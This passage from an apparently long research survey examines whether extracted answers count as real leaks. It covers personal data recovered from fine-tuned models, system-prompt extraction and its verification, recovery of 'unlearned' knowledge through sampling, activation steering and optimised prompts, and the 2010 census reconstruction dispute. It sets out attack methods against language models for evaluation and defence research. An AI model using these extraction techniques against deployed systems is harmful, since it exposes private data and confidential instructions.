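The 28% precision figure pools all the passages, so an address counts as true if it was hidden in any of them, even if the model produced it in the wrong place. The figure therefore doesn't show how many answers were right about a particular person. A misplaced address matters little if it contains its owner's name, but a misplaced phone number would lead the attacker to a stranger. Conversely, an address that counts as false may still be a real one from another email.

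In a second experiment, the attacker has a document with only the personal detail redacted, and the model gives one answer to fill the gap. After fine-tuning, LLaDA answered correctly for 40.5% of email addresses and 28.9% of phone numbers, up from 1.4% and 0.3%. About six in ten of the email addresses were still wrong, and the attacker can't tell from the results which ones.

The text after a gap can also help an attacker choose among candidate answers. With an ordinary model, LLaMA-2-7B, greedy decoding from the text before the gap gave the right email address in 35.9% of cases. In a different attack, the attacker sampled 16 candidates from the model, put each one into the document, and kept the one that made the whole text most likely, which gave the right address in 49.9% of cases. The true address presumably fits better with what follows, such as a signature or a reply.

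### Hidden system prompts

Companies that build products on language models usually give the model a system prompt, which is instructions that come before the conversation and that the user doesn't see. It may set the chatbot's tone, forbid certain topics or describe tools it can use. People regularly get chatbots to print what looks like their system prompt. But unless the company publishes the real one, outside researchers can't check whether the two match any more than attackers can.

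In an early attempt to deal with this, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023, *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*) trained a classifier to estimate whether an extracted text was the real prompt by comparing it with the results of other attempts on the same system. Close agreement suggests that the model is copying something, as in the attack on Evo 2. They trained and tested the classifier on prompts they knew, and it identified true extractions with high precision. Because this is a form of calibrated ranking, it is reliable only for systems that resemble those used to train it.

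*Just Ask* (2026) tested whether agreement between extraction attempts indicates accuracy on newer models. On a controlled set of systems with known prompts, agreement correlated at 0.94 with the extracted text's similarity to the real prompt. For other systems, whose prompts were unknown, the paper warns that agreement measures consistency and can't establish accuracy.

A correlation of 0.94 is strong evidence that agreement can usefully rank extractions, at least on systems like those in the controlled set. But a score that ranks well isn't necessarily calibrated, so 90% agreement may not mean a 90% match.

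There are several ways a model could repeat the same false text:

- It may have memorised another system prompt. Supposed system prompts circulate online and can end up in training data, so a model may recite one from an older version or a different product.
- The company may have planted a decoy by instructing the model to give a particular false text whenever someone asks.
- The model may give an accurate but incomplete copy, for example by always stopping at the same heading. The attempts would agree perfectly, and none of them would show that anything was missing.

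These are versions of case A, so more attempts wouldn't help. Rewording the request might not either, since every attempt draws on the same model and the same instructions. (Agreement between reconstructions is also at issue in the dispute over the 2010 US census.)

A researcher could rule out the first explanation with something like COVA's generic prompt, by giving the same model the same request without the product's instructions. If the model returns the same text, the text probably comes from training. This test wouldn't expose a decoy, because a decoy is part of the hidden instructions.

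An attacker can partly check extracted instructions against the chatbot's behaviour. If the extracted text says that the chatbot must answer in French when someone mentions Quebec, anyone can mention Quebec and see whether it does. A French answer would support that one line, although a model that had invented the whole text might also answer in French by chance. Lines about things that users can't observe, such as the reason for a rule, would remain unverified.

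## Experiments on models made to forget

Developers who remove knowledge from a model often check whether it is gone by asking each question once, with greedy decoding. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) objected that users who sample may see answers that greedy decoding never produces. They proposed judging unlearning by the whole distribution of a model's outputs, and derived bounds on how much a model could be leaking.

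For each question, the evaluator samples n answers and counts the number S that leak. If p is the chance that the next sample leaks, then with confidence 1 − α,

p ≤ the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S.

If no sample leaks, this limit is 1 − α^(1/n). With 200 samples and no leaks, p is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. This is limited reassurance, because at a leak rate of 1.5% the true answer would appear at least once in 128 samples about 85% of the time.

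Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The unlearning appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10%. The true rates are probably lower, since the limit is the highest rate that fits the samples. Even at a rate of 10%, an attacker would have to recognise one right answer among nine wrong ones.

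As a defence, they trained the model to vary its answers less when asked about forgotten material. If it always gives the same answer, the attacker gets only one candidate, and presence at k can't exceed single-answer accuracy. But this doesn't help if that answer is true. When Reisizadeh and colleagues later tested the defence on TOFU's questions about invented authors, the model leaked slightly more than it did with the method the defence was meant to improve.

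### Scoring the most revealing of k samples

Reisizadeh and colleagues wanted to measure how leakage grows when someone keeps asking. Each sampled response gets a score S between 0 (it reveals nothing) and 1 (it reveals the answer), and

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

the expected score of the most revealing of k independent samples. They estimate it from n = 200 samples per question. If each response is simply right or wrong, and c of the 200 are right,

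estimated leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k samples that contain no right answer. An evaluator could also draw just k samples and record the best score. That is correct on average too, but noisier.

At large k, the estimate is very sensitive to rare hits, so it matters a great deal whether those hits come from memory or luck. One right answer in 200 samples gives a question a leak@128 of 0.64, and two give it 0.87.

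Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example that looks like memory. They asked a model that had supposedly forgotten a set of BBC articles how much a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland. The answer, £45.50, appeared in two of 500 samples. After the pound sign, the model gave the digit 4 a probability of only 18%, but once it had sampled the 4, it gave the 5 a probability of 64% and the final digits 86%.

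### How often a model that never saw the answers gets them right

The main test used 400 TOFU questions on 20 invented authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied unlearning methods to make it forget the 20. They also had a reference model trained only on the other 180. A separate language model judged whether each response implied the true answer.

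The unlearning method GradDiff trains the model away from the true answers while continuing to train it on the authors it should remember. NPO (negative preference optimization) penalises the model for giving a true answer a high probability compared with the original model, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of it. LoUK and PMC are competing methods, and RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method.

The scores below are for a temperature of 1 with no top-p restriction. Subtracting the retrained model's score gives the last two columns.

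| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Excess at 1 | Excess at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | +0.119 | +0.264 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0 | 0 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 | +0.092 | +0.213 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | +0.037 | +0.123 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 | −0.120 | −0.020 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.149 | −0.159 | −0.473 |
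| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 | −0.168 | −0.581 |

NPO had a leak@128 of 0.745, but a model that had never seen the authors scored 0.622, so guesswork could account for about five-sixths of NPO's score.

Drawing more samples makes the difference between the original and retrained models clearer only up to a point. The original model's lead grows from 0.119 with one sample to 0.283 with 32, then falls to 0.264 with 128, as the retrained model starts to catch up through its extra guesses.

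Reisizadeh and colleagues also report how often the greedy answer was true, which is the single-answer accuracy of an attacker who asks once and believes the reply. It was 34.3% for the original model, 19.0% for NPO and 8.3% for the retrained model. Subtracting the retrained model's result under each way of counting gives a surprising comparison:

| Model | Excess in true greedy answers | Excess in leak@128 |
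|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.0 points | 26.4 points |
| GradDiff | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| NPO with Scholten and colleagues' defence | 16.9 | 14.2 |
| NPO | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| BLUR-NPO | 1.2 | −7.0 |

Counting only the greedy answer cuts NPO's apparent leak rate from 74.5% to 19.0%, but the amount by which NPO's rate exceeds the retrained model's falls only from 12.3 points to 10.7. For the original model and GradDiff, the excess hardly changes. So on this test, the stricter count mostly removes guesswork that a comparison with the retrained model would have removed anyway.

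The close match is partly luck. The excess depends on k, and a model can't raise presence much on questions that the retrained model already gets right within 128 tries. Greedy decoding is also just one way to choose an answer, and an attacker might have a better one. Still, greedy answers distinguish the original model from the retrained one more clearly than leak@128 does. The original model's greedy answer was true four times as often as the retrained model's, while its leak@128 was only 1.4 times as high.

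With top-p at 0.2, drawing more samples barely increased leakage, even at a temperature of 1. A company that controls these settings could keep rare answers from appearing, though this wouldn't stop someone who has the model's weights.

### Why the retrained model guesses so well

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also found that a retrained TOFU model often answered questions about the forgotten authors correctly, including some whose answers seem hard to guess. It suggested that these authors resemble the retained ones closely enough for the model to infer some of the answers.

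In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned the TOFU profiles into multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on questions it hadn't seen rose significantly. The profiles describe supposedly unrelated authors, but GPT-4 invented them all, so their lives probably follow similar patterns.

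Some questions also hint at the right answer. One asks how an author identifies in terms of gender, and the true answer is that the author is part of the LGBTQ+ community. A model could easily guess this just from being asked.

Other answers are much harder to guess. One question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a particular date in 1930. The answer is Moshe Ben-David. In the most revealing of 128 responses, the retrained model still answered Amos Golan, while the NPO model gave the correct name. This is good evidence that NPO left some of the information in the model. The BLUR-NPO model answered Yossi Ben-David, which the evaluation counted as successful forgetting even though the surname is correct.

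An average over all 400 questions mixes these two kinds of hit. It would be more informative to compare the two models question by question, giving little weight to answers the retrained model often finds.

The judge also affects the scores. Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, also sampled unlearned TOFU models repeatedly, but used a different language model to judge whether each response revealed the answer. Even with 1,000 samples, they found leaks on fewer than 2% of the questions for some methods and on about 45% for the worst. They used different unlearned models and prompts, so a stricter judge may not fully explain why their scores were much lower than Reisizadeh and colleagues'. But a leak rate from one judge shouldn't be compared with a baseline from another.

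### News articles and lucky numbers

The scores are higher still on MUSE-News. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked 100 questions about BBC articles and measured how much of the short correct answer appeared in the response. With 128 samples, the original model scored 0.97, NPO 0.94, GradDiff 0.93 and BLUR-NPO 0.79.

The paper's table of these scores leaves out the retrained model, but its examples show that this model also had hits. One question asks which new number will replace 666 on a bus route to the Polish town of Hel. The retrained model gave the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 samples. A model could plausibly guess a number so close to 666. Other examples include its answers that hackers stole more than 100 gigabytes from a Russian weapons maker and that a company wanted to cut 11,000 jobs. Both figures match the forgotten articles. The model may have guessed them or learned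 them from articles kept in its training data.

Some of the recorded leaks would also be of little use to an attacker. When asked how many job cuts Vodafone had announced, BLUR-NPO at one point produced "around 11,000 BT has cut". The number is right, but the company is wrong. An evaluator can spot the 11,000 because they already have the answer, but a reader without it would be misinformed.

### A sufficient condition, but not a necessary one

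Reisizadeh and colleagues score the most revealing of k samples because, they argue, if even that response leaks nothing, the unlearning has succeeded. For the questions and wordings they tested, this is a reasonable argument for a cautious developer.

A leak@128 score of 0.6 is no evidence that unlearning failed, because the retrained model, which is a success by definition, scored 0.622. The results do show incomplete forgetting for GradDiff and NPO, which scored above the retrained model at every k. BLUR-NPO scored below it.

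A model with a low average score can still leak on individual questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked about an invented author, Ji-Yeon Park, who writes books on leadership. In 128 samples, the retrained model's most revealing answer was "psychology". BLUR-NPO's most revealing answer was "leadership", so it leaked on this question despite its lower overall score.

RULE, the paper's own method, tries to remove every true answer that sampling can find. In each round of training, it samples many responses to the questions, checks them against the correct answers, adds the leaking responses to the material to be forgotten, and trains the model again. On TOFU, this lowered leak@128 to 0.041 with no loss of accuracy on the retained authors. It was less successful on MUSE-News, where leak@128 was still 0.68 and the score on retained articles fell from 0.32 to 0.20.

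### When a model does worse than an ignorant one

The retrained model gives the true answer in about 17% of its samples, and the RULE model does so in 0.1%. The RULE model therefore behaves differently from one that never saw the authors, because it avoids answers that such a model would often guess.

A developer who wants to keep dangerous information from users may want the unlearned model to avoid the right answer. Avoidance is more of a problem for a right to erasure, because it can reveal what was supposed to be erased. Suppose a person must have been born in one of four cities, and an uninformed model names each a quarter of the time. The chance that it never names a particular city in 20 samples is only 0.3% (0.75^20). If the unlearned model names only three of the cities in 20 samples, an attacker can be fairly sure that the person was born in the fourth.

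Most questions don't come with four options, so the attacker would need another source of plausible answers, such as a similar model without the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could exploit RULE this way.

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attacker who has the model from before unlearning, can query the unlearned one, and tries to work out whose information the developer removed and which questions the model can no longer answer. Because suppressing an answer can reveal what was forgotten, the paper proposes that the unlearned model's behaviour should be indistinguishable from normal, which is a different goal from minimizing leak@k.

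*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tests a weaker attacker, who sees only the text of the responses and tries to tell whether a question was on the list to be forgotten. The tests compare forgotten questions with similar ones about authors who were in no training data. One clue is how closely a response resembles stock phrases such as "I don't know". For a retrained model, the attacker performs at about chance (an AUROC near 0.5), which is the desired result of unlearning.

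Retraining doesn't protect against every attacker, however. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), the attacker has the model from before and after exact unlearning, along with the first few words of each deleted passage. The attacker uses the differences between the two models' probabilities to guide the search for the deleted text. If an old copy of a model is still in circulation, deleting text from the new version can therefore help an attacker extract that text from the old one.

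### The same problem with pictures

High baselines also occur outside TOFU, which tests models on invented writers. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, found a higher one for models that answer questions about images. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and chose 100 of them for the models to forget. Models trained on all 1,000 answered 95–100% of those 100 correctly, while models trained without them still answered 77–85% correctly.

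Each model gave only one answer per question, so these high scores don't come from repeated guessing. Khan and colleagues attribute them to a model's ability to infer some answers from the data it keeps. If the aim is to match retraining, the best an unlearning method could do was lower accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Evaluators who compare an unlearned model only with the original would miss this. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines forget quality as 1 minus the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the original model's. In one of Khan and colleagues' experiments, the original model had 99% accuracy and the retrained one 81%. Perfect unlearning would therefore have a forget quality of only 18%, and a method that ruined the model could score much higher.

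Khan and colleagues made 234 unlearned models, using six methods at three training strengths. At the weakest setting, the methods with the lowest accuracy on forgotten questions usually came closest to the retrained model's scores. At the strongest setting, the order reversed because those methods scored far below the retrained model and also damaged the model's other abilities. In one comparison of six methods, the order reversed completely.

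Matching the retrained model's scores didn't make a model's internal activations match too. Of the 170 models that still worked well on retained questions, 132 had scores closer to the retrained model's than the original model's were, but 159 had internal activations further from the retrained model's than the original's were.

One of the tests resembles self-consistency. Khan and colleagues trained some models on questions with the options in several orders, then applied unlearning. They looked at science questions that the unlearned models got wrong in the original order. The models answered 25% of these correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On a second set of questions, the rates were almost the same (9% and 7%).

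An attacker could shuffle the options and trust an answer that stays the same. The 25% doesn't show how reliable this would be, because it counts only the stable answers that were right and leaves out those that were wrong.

### Picking out the forgotten answer

Seyitoğlu and colleagues apply their requirement that an attack identify the true answer to unlearned models. They point out that choosing an answer is easy before unlearning, because the model's most frequent answer is usually right if it learned the answer at all. After unlearning, the right answer may still appear, but less often than a wrong one.

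Their attack is meant to make it common again by altering the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They took a question about Harry Potter and wrote versions with the characters' names replaced. They then subtracted the average activations for these versions from the activations for the real question, which gave a direction that roughly represents the forgotten topic. They added this direction back while the model produced the first token of its answer. An attacker needs access to the model's internals to do this, but doesn't need to know the answer.

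They used the same Harry Potter model as Scholten and colleagues. For each of 62 questions, they sampled 2,000 short answers at a high temperature. They counted how often each word appeared, ignoring common words such as "the", and scored each answer by its most frequent word, much like a majority vote over keywords.

| Model | AUC of the word-frequency score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before unlearning | 0.98 |
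| After unlearning | 0.75 |
| After unlearning, with steering | 0.92 |

AUC, the same measure as AUROC, is 0.5 for a random score. Even someone who can only sample the model, without access to its internals, could reach 0.75. An evaluation based on greedy decoding would have missed this signal.

The figures don't show for how many of the 62 questions the most frequent word was correct, which an attacker who wants one answer per question would need to know. Seyitoğlu and colleagues also chose questions that were easy for the original model. And they didn't run the same word count on a model that had never seen Harry Potter, which would have shown how well it does on guesses alone.

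The attack failed on narrower deletions. For almost all of 40 TOFU questions about two invented authors, steering left the correct answer as rare as before or made it rarer. Seyitoğlu and colleagues think the results differ because facts about Harry Potter's world are so densely connected. A model can link Harry to his best friend through their school, their adventures and many articles about the books. It may have learned an invented author's birthplace from a single sentence, so removing that connection leaves no other route to the answer.

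They also tried steering on single facts that they had replaced with false ones, using the editing method ROME. Steering made the false answer less likely, but it spread the probability over many other answers instead of restoring the true one. This partly answers a question that Patil and colleagues' experiments on planted answers left open. An attacker with access to the model's internals may be able to tell that an answer is a decoy without finding out what it replaced.

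In two examples, the true answer was still among the 40 most likely tokens. One prompt asked for the mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong and the other for the nationality of Tapio Kantanen. Seyitoğlu and colleagues explain that a model can make a good guess from the names alone, because the first looks Korean and the second Finnish. The edit changed what the model associated with one person and left its general knowledge of names intact.

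An evaluator who counted any hit among 40 candidates would have recorded two leaks here. The answers stayed near the top because they were easy to guess, just as "Spain" is a good guess for the location of a university with Madrid in its name. A model would still make such guesses after any unlearning method that left it otherwise intact, and a retrained model would probably list them too.

Little later work has examined how to choose among an unlearned model's answers. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) reports AUC and word-frequency results for a steering attack on several unlearning methods and three topics. After NPO, the AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 across tests with and without an extra penalty. After gradient ascent, which trains the model away from the text, it was exactly 0.50. Before unlearning, the model scored only about 0.42, so a high AUC in these tests can't simply mean that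 a model knows more.

### Attacks that may supply the answer themselves

A stronger attack finds more forgotten answers, but it may also add answers the model no longer had. Some evaluators fine-tune an unlearned model on harmless retained data and treat any recovered answers as proof that the knowledge was only hidden. Feng and colleagues found that, on TOFU, the same fine-tuning also improves a model that never had the knowledge.

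Prompts can have a similar effect. Earlier researchers had searched for a string of 100 tokens that, placed in front of a question, helped an unlearned model answer hazardous biology questions. With it, the model got about 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions right. Feng and colleagues estimated the information involved:

answers recovered: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

capacity of the prompt: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

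The prompt was therefore long enough, in principle, to contain all the answers. But the search used fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how a prompt tuned on so few could include answers to the other 1,290 unless the search also used a model that contained them.

Feng and colleagues tried a case in which the answers were available. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, used that model and seven questions to find a prompt, and gave the prompt to the ordinary version of the model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that a prompt can inject knowledge. The ordinary model had never been through unlearning, so the prompt might also have helped it use knowledge it already had. Either way, higher accuracy under an optimised prompt is not enough to show that unlearning failed.

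The result also depends on how the model has to answer. With one optimised prompt, an unlearned model answered correctly 53.9% of the time in multiple-choice format, but only 26.3% of the time when it had to write out its answers. The prompt may mainly have made the model better at choosing among given options.

In Rybak and colleagues' attack, a second language model with access to the hidden answer writes and improves prompts for the unlearned model. This found many more answers than repeated sampling did, but the prompts may hint at the answer, and a real attacker who already had the answer would not need the attack.

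Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may add. A simpler check for TOFU is to run the same attack on the retrained model. If the attack gets the same answers from both models, it hasn't shown that the unlearned model remembers anything.

A test can use many wordings of a question instead of optimised prompts, but a question can still contain part of the answer. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) count a fact as forgotten only if none of their questions about it gets the model to reveal it. For the Challenger disaster, they wrote questions about 25 facts, each in 15 variants. Some ask for a fact directly, and some refer to the disaster without naming it. Others give the fact and ask for the event, such as which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A model could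 guess that answer by luck because there were only a handful of space shuttles.

The choice of questions changed which methods looked best. After training on an older dataset, the method RMU seemed better than NPO on direct questions, with 4% of the facts still known after RMU and 16% after NPO. When indirect questions were included, the figures were 80% for RMU and 28% for NPO. A few lucky guesses can't explain such a large reversal. It shows that a model's failure to reveal a fact under one wording doesn't establish that the model has forgotten it.

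### How the rankings change

On TOFU, the order of the methods changes little between scoring a single answer and scoring presence at k. BLUR-NPO leaks less than NPO, and NPO leaks less than GradDiff, whether one counts greedy answers or the best of 128 samples. LoUK is an exception, since it leaks less than BLUR-NPO for up to 64 samples but more at 128 (0.602 against 0.552). On MUSE-News, BLUR-NPO leaks less than RULE with one sample and more with two or more.

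Comparing the methods with the retrained model changes the order far more. RULE is the best method on TOFU if lower is always better, but it is the furthest from the target at both k = 1 and k = 128 if the aim is to behave like a model that never saw the authors. NPO is the closest with one sample and LoUK is the closest with 128, although each is much further from the target at the other setting.

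Nobody seems to have ranked these methods by how often a majority vote finds the forgotten answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues give figures that allow a rough guess for one model. On the 19% of questions where the model's greedy answer was true, 62% of its samples were true, so a vote would usually succeed. On the rest, 10.7% of samples were true on average. A vote could succeed there only if the false answers were scattered, as in case B, and the published figures don't show whether they were.

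Testing whether an attacker could find the true answer by picking the most common one would take little work, because Reisizadeh and colleagues already generated 200 responses per question for every model, including the retrained one. Someone would have to group the responses that give the same answer and check how often the most common answer to each question is true. Doing the same for the retrained model would show how many of those successes an attacker could have had by guessing.

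The samples could also show whether confidence helps an attacker pick out the true answer. An attacker might accept an answer only when it leads the others by a wide margin, and an evaluator could plot precision against recall under this rule for both the unlearned and retrained models. It would be evidence of a usable leak if the unlearned model's confident answers were right much more often than the retrained model's. If the two curves were the same, the true answers on the unlearned model's lists would be no more useful to an attacker than good guesses.

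## The dispute over reconstructing the 2010 US census

The largest public argument over whether an unconfirmed answer counts as a leak is about census tables. After the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people. The Bureau's researchers later used some of the tables to rebuild individual records. Largely because of the results, the Bureau added random noise to its tables for the 2020 census. Critics objected that the noise damaged the data, and that an outsider could never have known which of the rebuilt records were right.

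### Turning tables back into records

The Bureau publishes many of its tables for census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes a block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows a single resident, who is White. A second shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows no Hispanic residents. Combining the tables gives a complete record of the resident's sex, age range, race and ethnicity, which no single one of them contains.

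Larger blocks need algebra. The unknowns are the numbers of residents with each combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity, and every published count is a sum of some of these unknowns. For example:

White men aged 67–69 = (Hispanic White men aged 67–69) + (non-Hispanic White men aged 67–69)

Each unknown must be a whole number, zero or higher. A program called a solver then looks for values that satisfy all the equations. In one Alabama block with 16 residents, the tables show one man aged 67 to 69, one White man in that age group and no Hispanic residents. The man must therefore be White and non-Hispanic, although 12 of the 16 residents are Black.

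The block tables also give the exact number of men and women in each of 38 age groups. Each group covers a single year of age up to 21, and most cover two to five years after that. An attacker who reconstructs a block can therefore be wrong only about race, ethnicity and the exact year of age within a group. For exact ages, the attacker has to use tables for census tracts, which are larger areas of about 4,000 people.

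### Adding names

A reconstructed record has no name on it. To attach one, the attacker needs another file that lists people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, such as a commercial marketing database. The Bureau's researchers distinguish three results:

- A **reconstruction** is a set of unnamed records that fits the published tables.
- A **putative re-identification** is a match between a reconstructed record and a named person with the same block, sex and age. The attacker adds the record's race and ethnicity to what they know about that person.
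- A **confirmed re-identification** is a putative one that turns out to be right when the Bureau compares it with the person's real census response.

An outside attacker gets only putative re-identifications, because the Bureau keeps the responses secret. The attack's precision is the fraction of putative re-identifications that are confirmed.

In 2018 slides, the U.S. Census Bureau acknowledged a vulnerability but called the risk of re-identification small. By 2021 its assessment had changed. According to The Census Project's *Census Bureau Lead Researcher Tells Court Importance of Protecting Data* (2021), the Bureau's chief scientist, John Abowd, told a court that an attacker could re-identify at least 52 million people, or around 179 million (58% of the population) with better outside data. The 179 million were the correct matches among 238 million putative ones, so about a quarter of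 the putative matches were wrong.

The Bureau also reported that 46% of the reconstructed records matched real ones on every variable. Abowd and colleagues later put the figure at 46.6% when ages had to match to the year, and at 91.9% when they only had to fall in the same age group. Most of the mismatches were therefore small errors in age.

### Many reconstructions fit the same tables

The Bureau's early claims relied on a single reconstruction. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a huge number of other reconstructions would fit the tables equally well. One Wyoming tract has 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29. The tract tables show that one is 25, seven are 26, two are 27, two are 28 and one is 29, but not which block each man lives in, so there are 13 × 792 × 10 × 3 = 308,880 ways to assign the ages.

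Muralidhar made ten reconstructions of all 338 men in that age group and matched each one to a simulated file of named people. Each reconstruction matched 76–81% of the records to somebody, close to the Bureau's national rate of 77%. But any two reconstructions gave a record the same identity only 16% of the time on average, and no record got the same identity in all ten. If an attacker claimed to have identified someone, the Bureau could answer with another reconstruction that fitted the tables just as well and pointed to somebody else.

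This is a good objection to relying on one reconstruction. But much of the disagreement between reconstructions comes from exact ages, which an attacker often doesn't need. In 26 of the blocks, only one man was aged 25 to 29. Some reconstructions gave him the wrong exact age, so the match failed. If Muralidhar had matched on age group instead, that man would have received the same identity every time.

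The objection is stronger for blocks where several people of the same sex and age group differ in race. One of Muralidhar's blocks had ten men aged 25 to 29, of whom four were White and non-Hispanic, four were Black and non-Hispanic, and two were Hispanic. The tables don't show which man was of which race.

### What a guesser would get right

Other critics compared the attack with guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper (2022), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, simulated a random reconstruction from national statistics and found it about as effective as the Bureau's. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, used simple statistical inference to do better than the Bureau's attack. He called his method a "non-attack" because census data are supposed to allow such inference.

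Abowd and colleagues' own figures support the critics on this point. They compared the reconstruction with simply guessing that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity in their block. They made the comparison first with commercial data from around 2010, and then with names, ages and addresses as accurate as the census.

| Method | Confirmed, commercial data | Precision | Confirmed, accurate data | Precision |
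|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 68.5 million | 41.2% | 208.5 million | 77.9% |
| Guessing the block's commonest race and ethnicity | 76.3 million | 45.9% | 205.1 million | 76.6% |

With data that an attacker could have bought at the time, guessing worked better than the reconstruction.

However, such a guesser is wrong about nearly everyone who differs from most of their neighbours. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing "White" for everyone is right 90% of the time but wrong about the Asian resident. An attacker who gets that person's race right from the tables has probably learned it from the person's own census response.

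Abowd and colleagues therefore ask what an attacker could have inferred about a person if that person's response had been left out. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White, so anyone could probably guess the race of a resident who never filled in the form. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues similarly distinguish learning that smoking causes cancer from learning a particular patient's medical details. By this standard, most of the 68.5 million confirmed re-identifications are not evidence of a leak, but an average over the whole population can hide a serious leak about a minority.

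### Ranking records by how often they recur

If many reconstructions fit the tables, an attacker can look for records that most of them share. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into an attack:

1. Start with a set of random records.
2. Adjust the set gradually until its statistics are close to the published ones. To make small adjustments possible, the program temporarily treats categories such as race as continuous numbers.
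3. Round the results, partly at random, to get possible records again.
4. Repeat the process until there are 100 reconstructions.
5. Pool them, count the copies of each distinct record, and rank the records from most to least frequent.

Like self-consistency, the attack treats agreement as a sign of truth. To measure its success, Dick and colleagues use

match rate at k = (number of the top k records that are in the real data) ÷ k.

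Every false record among the top k lowers this score, so it measures precision rather than whether a true record appears among the top k.

They give a Bayesian argument that recurring records should tend to be real. Suppose the attacker starts with a probability for every possible population, and the real population is a random draw from that distribution. The published tables rule out most populations. If each run of the attack drew one of the remaining populations with the right probability, the real population would be statistically like the result of another run. A record that appeared in 90 of 100 runs would then have about a 90% chance of being real. The share of solutions containing a record would measure how uncertain it was, even if many solutions fit the tables.

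Dick and colleagues call the assumption about the draws unrealistic. Their program searches for a good fit and isn't guaranteed to find the possible populations with the right probabilities. They also acknowledge that their scores are not calibrated, so an attacker can't tell whether 95% or 60% of the top 100 records are real.

They tested the attack on synthetic records from 50 tracts and 300 blocks, which the Bureau had designed to resemble the real ones. They compared the attack with baselines that rank records by how common they are in some population, starting with the whole country and narrowing to the state, the county, the tract and finally the block. For the narrowest baseline, they split the area's records into two halves, attacked the statistics of one half and used the other half to guess. A real attacker would hardly ever have such good information.

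When it started from random records, the attack beat every baseline except the narrowest. In the tract tests, when the records didn't have to include the right block, more than 90% of the top-ranked records were real, down to a rank equal to about half the number of distinct real records. When the attack started from the narrowest baseline's records, it beat that baseline too. The published statistics must therefore have added information that even the records of very similar people did not provide.

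### The most certain records are the commonest

A high match rate doesn't mean the attacker can identify anyone. Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, reran the attack with the original code and counted how many people in the data shared each record. The more people shared a record, the more often it appeared in the reconstructions, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.99 depending on the test. The top-ranked record was always the most common one in the data. In the most extreme case, about 800 people in a block shared it, so an attacker would have about a 1 in 800 chance of picking the intended person from among them.

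Unique records are more useful for identifying people, but they ranked low. They made up about 10% of the records in the block tests and 2% in the tract tests.

Part of this pattern follows from how the attack counts records. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, one record appears five times in each of 40 runs and another appears once in every run. The first ranks higher because it has 200 copies and the second has 100, although by the Bayesian argument the second is more likely to be real. An attacker could avoid this problem by counting the runs in which a record appears instead of its copies.

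Sánchez and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could find unique people at the bottom of the ranking. Records that appeared only one to three times across all 100 reconstructions were almost never real. But this is a weak test, because a unique record that the tables determine should appear about once per reconstruction, or about 100 times in all.

They report that in the block tests with random starts, the attack's complete lists included about 97% of the distinct real records. But the attack also produced about eight false records for every distinct real record in the data, so only about one in ten of the distinct records on the lists was real. An evaluator who counted any hit would report almost total leakage, while an attacker who chose records without the ranking would usually pick false ones.

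### Learning about people without picking out their record

Dick, Dwork and colleagues answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reply to Sanchéz et al* (2023) by arguing that an attacker can learn about people without knowing which record belongs to whom. In the example that Sánchez and colleagues quote from it, a survey includes two 46-year-old married men with the same race and level of education. If their records are identical, an attacker who reconstructs that record learns the citizenship and income of both men.

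Sánchez and colleagues respond that this works only under three conditions:

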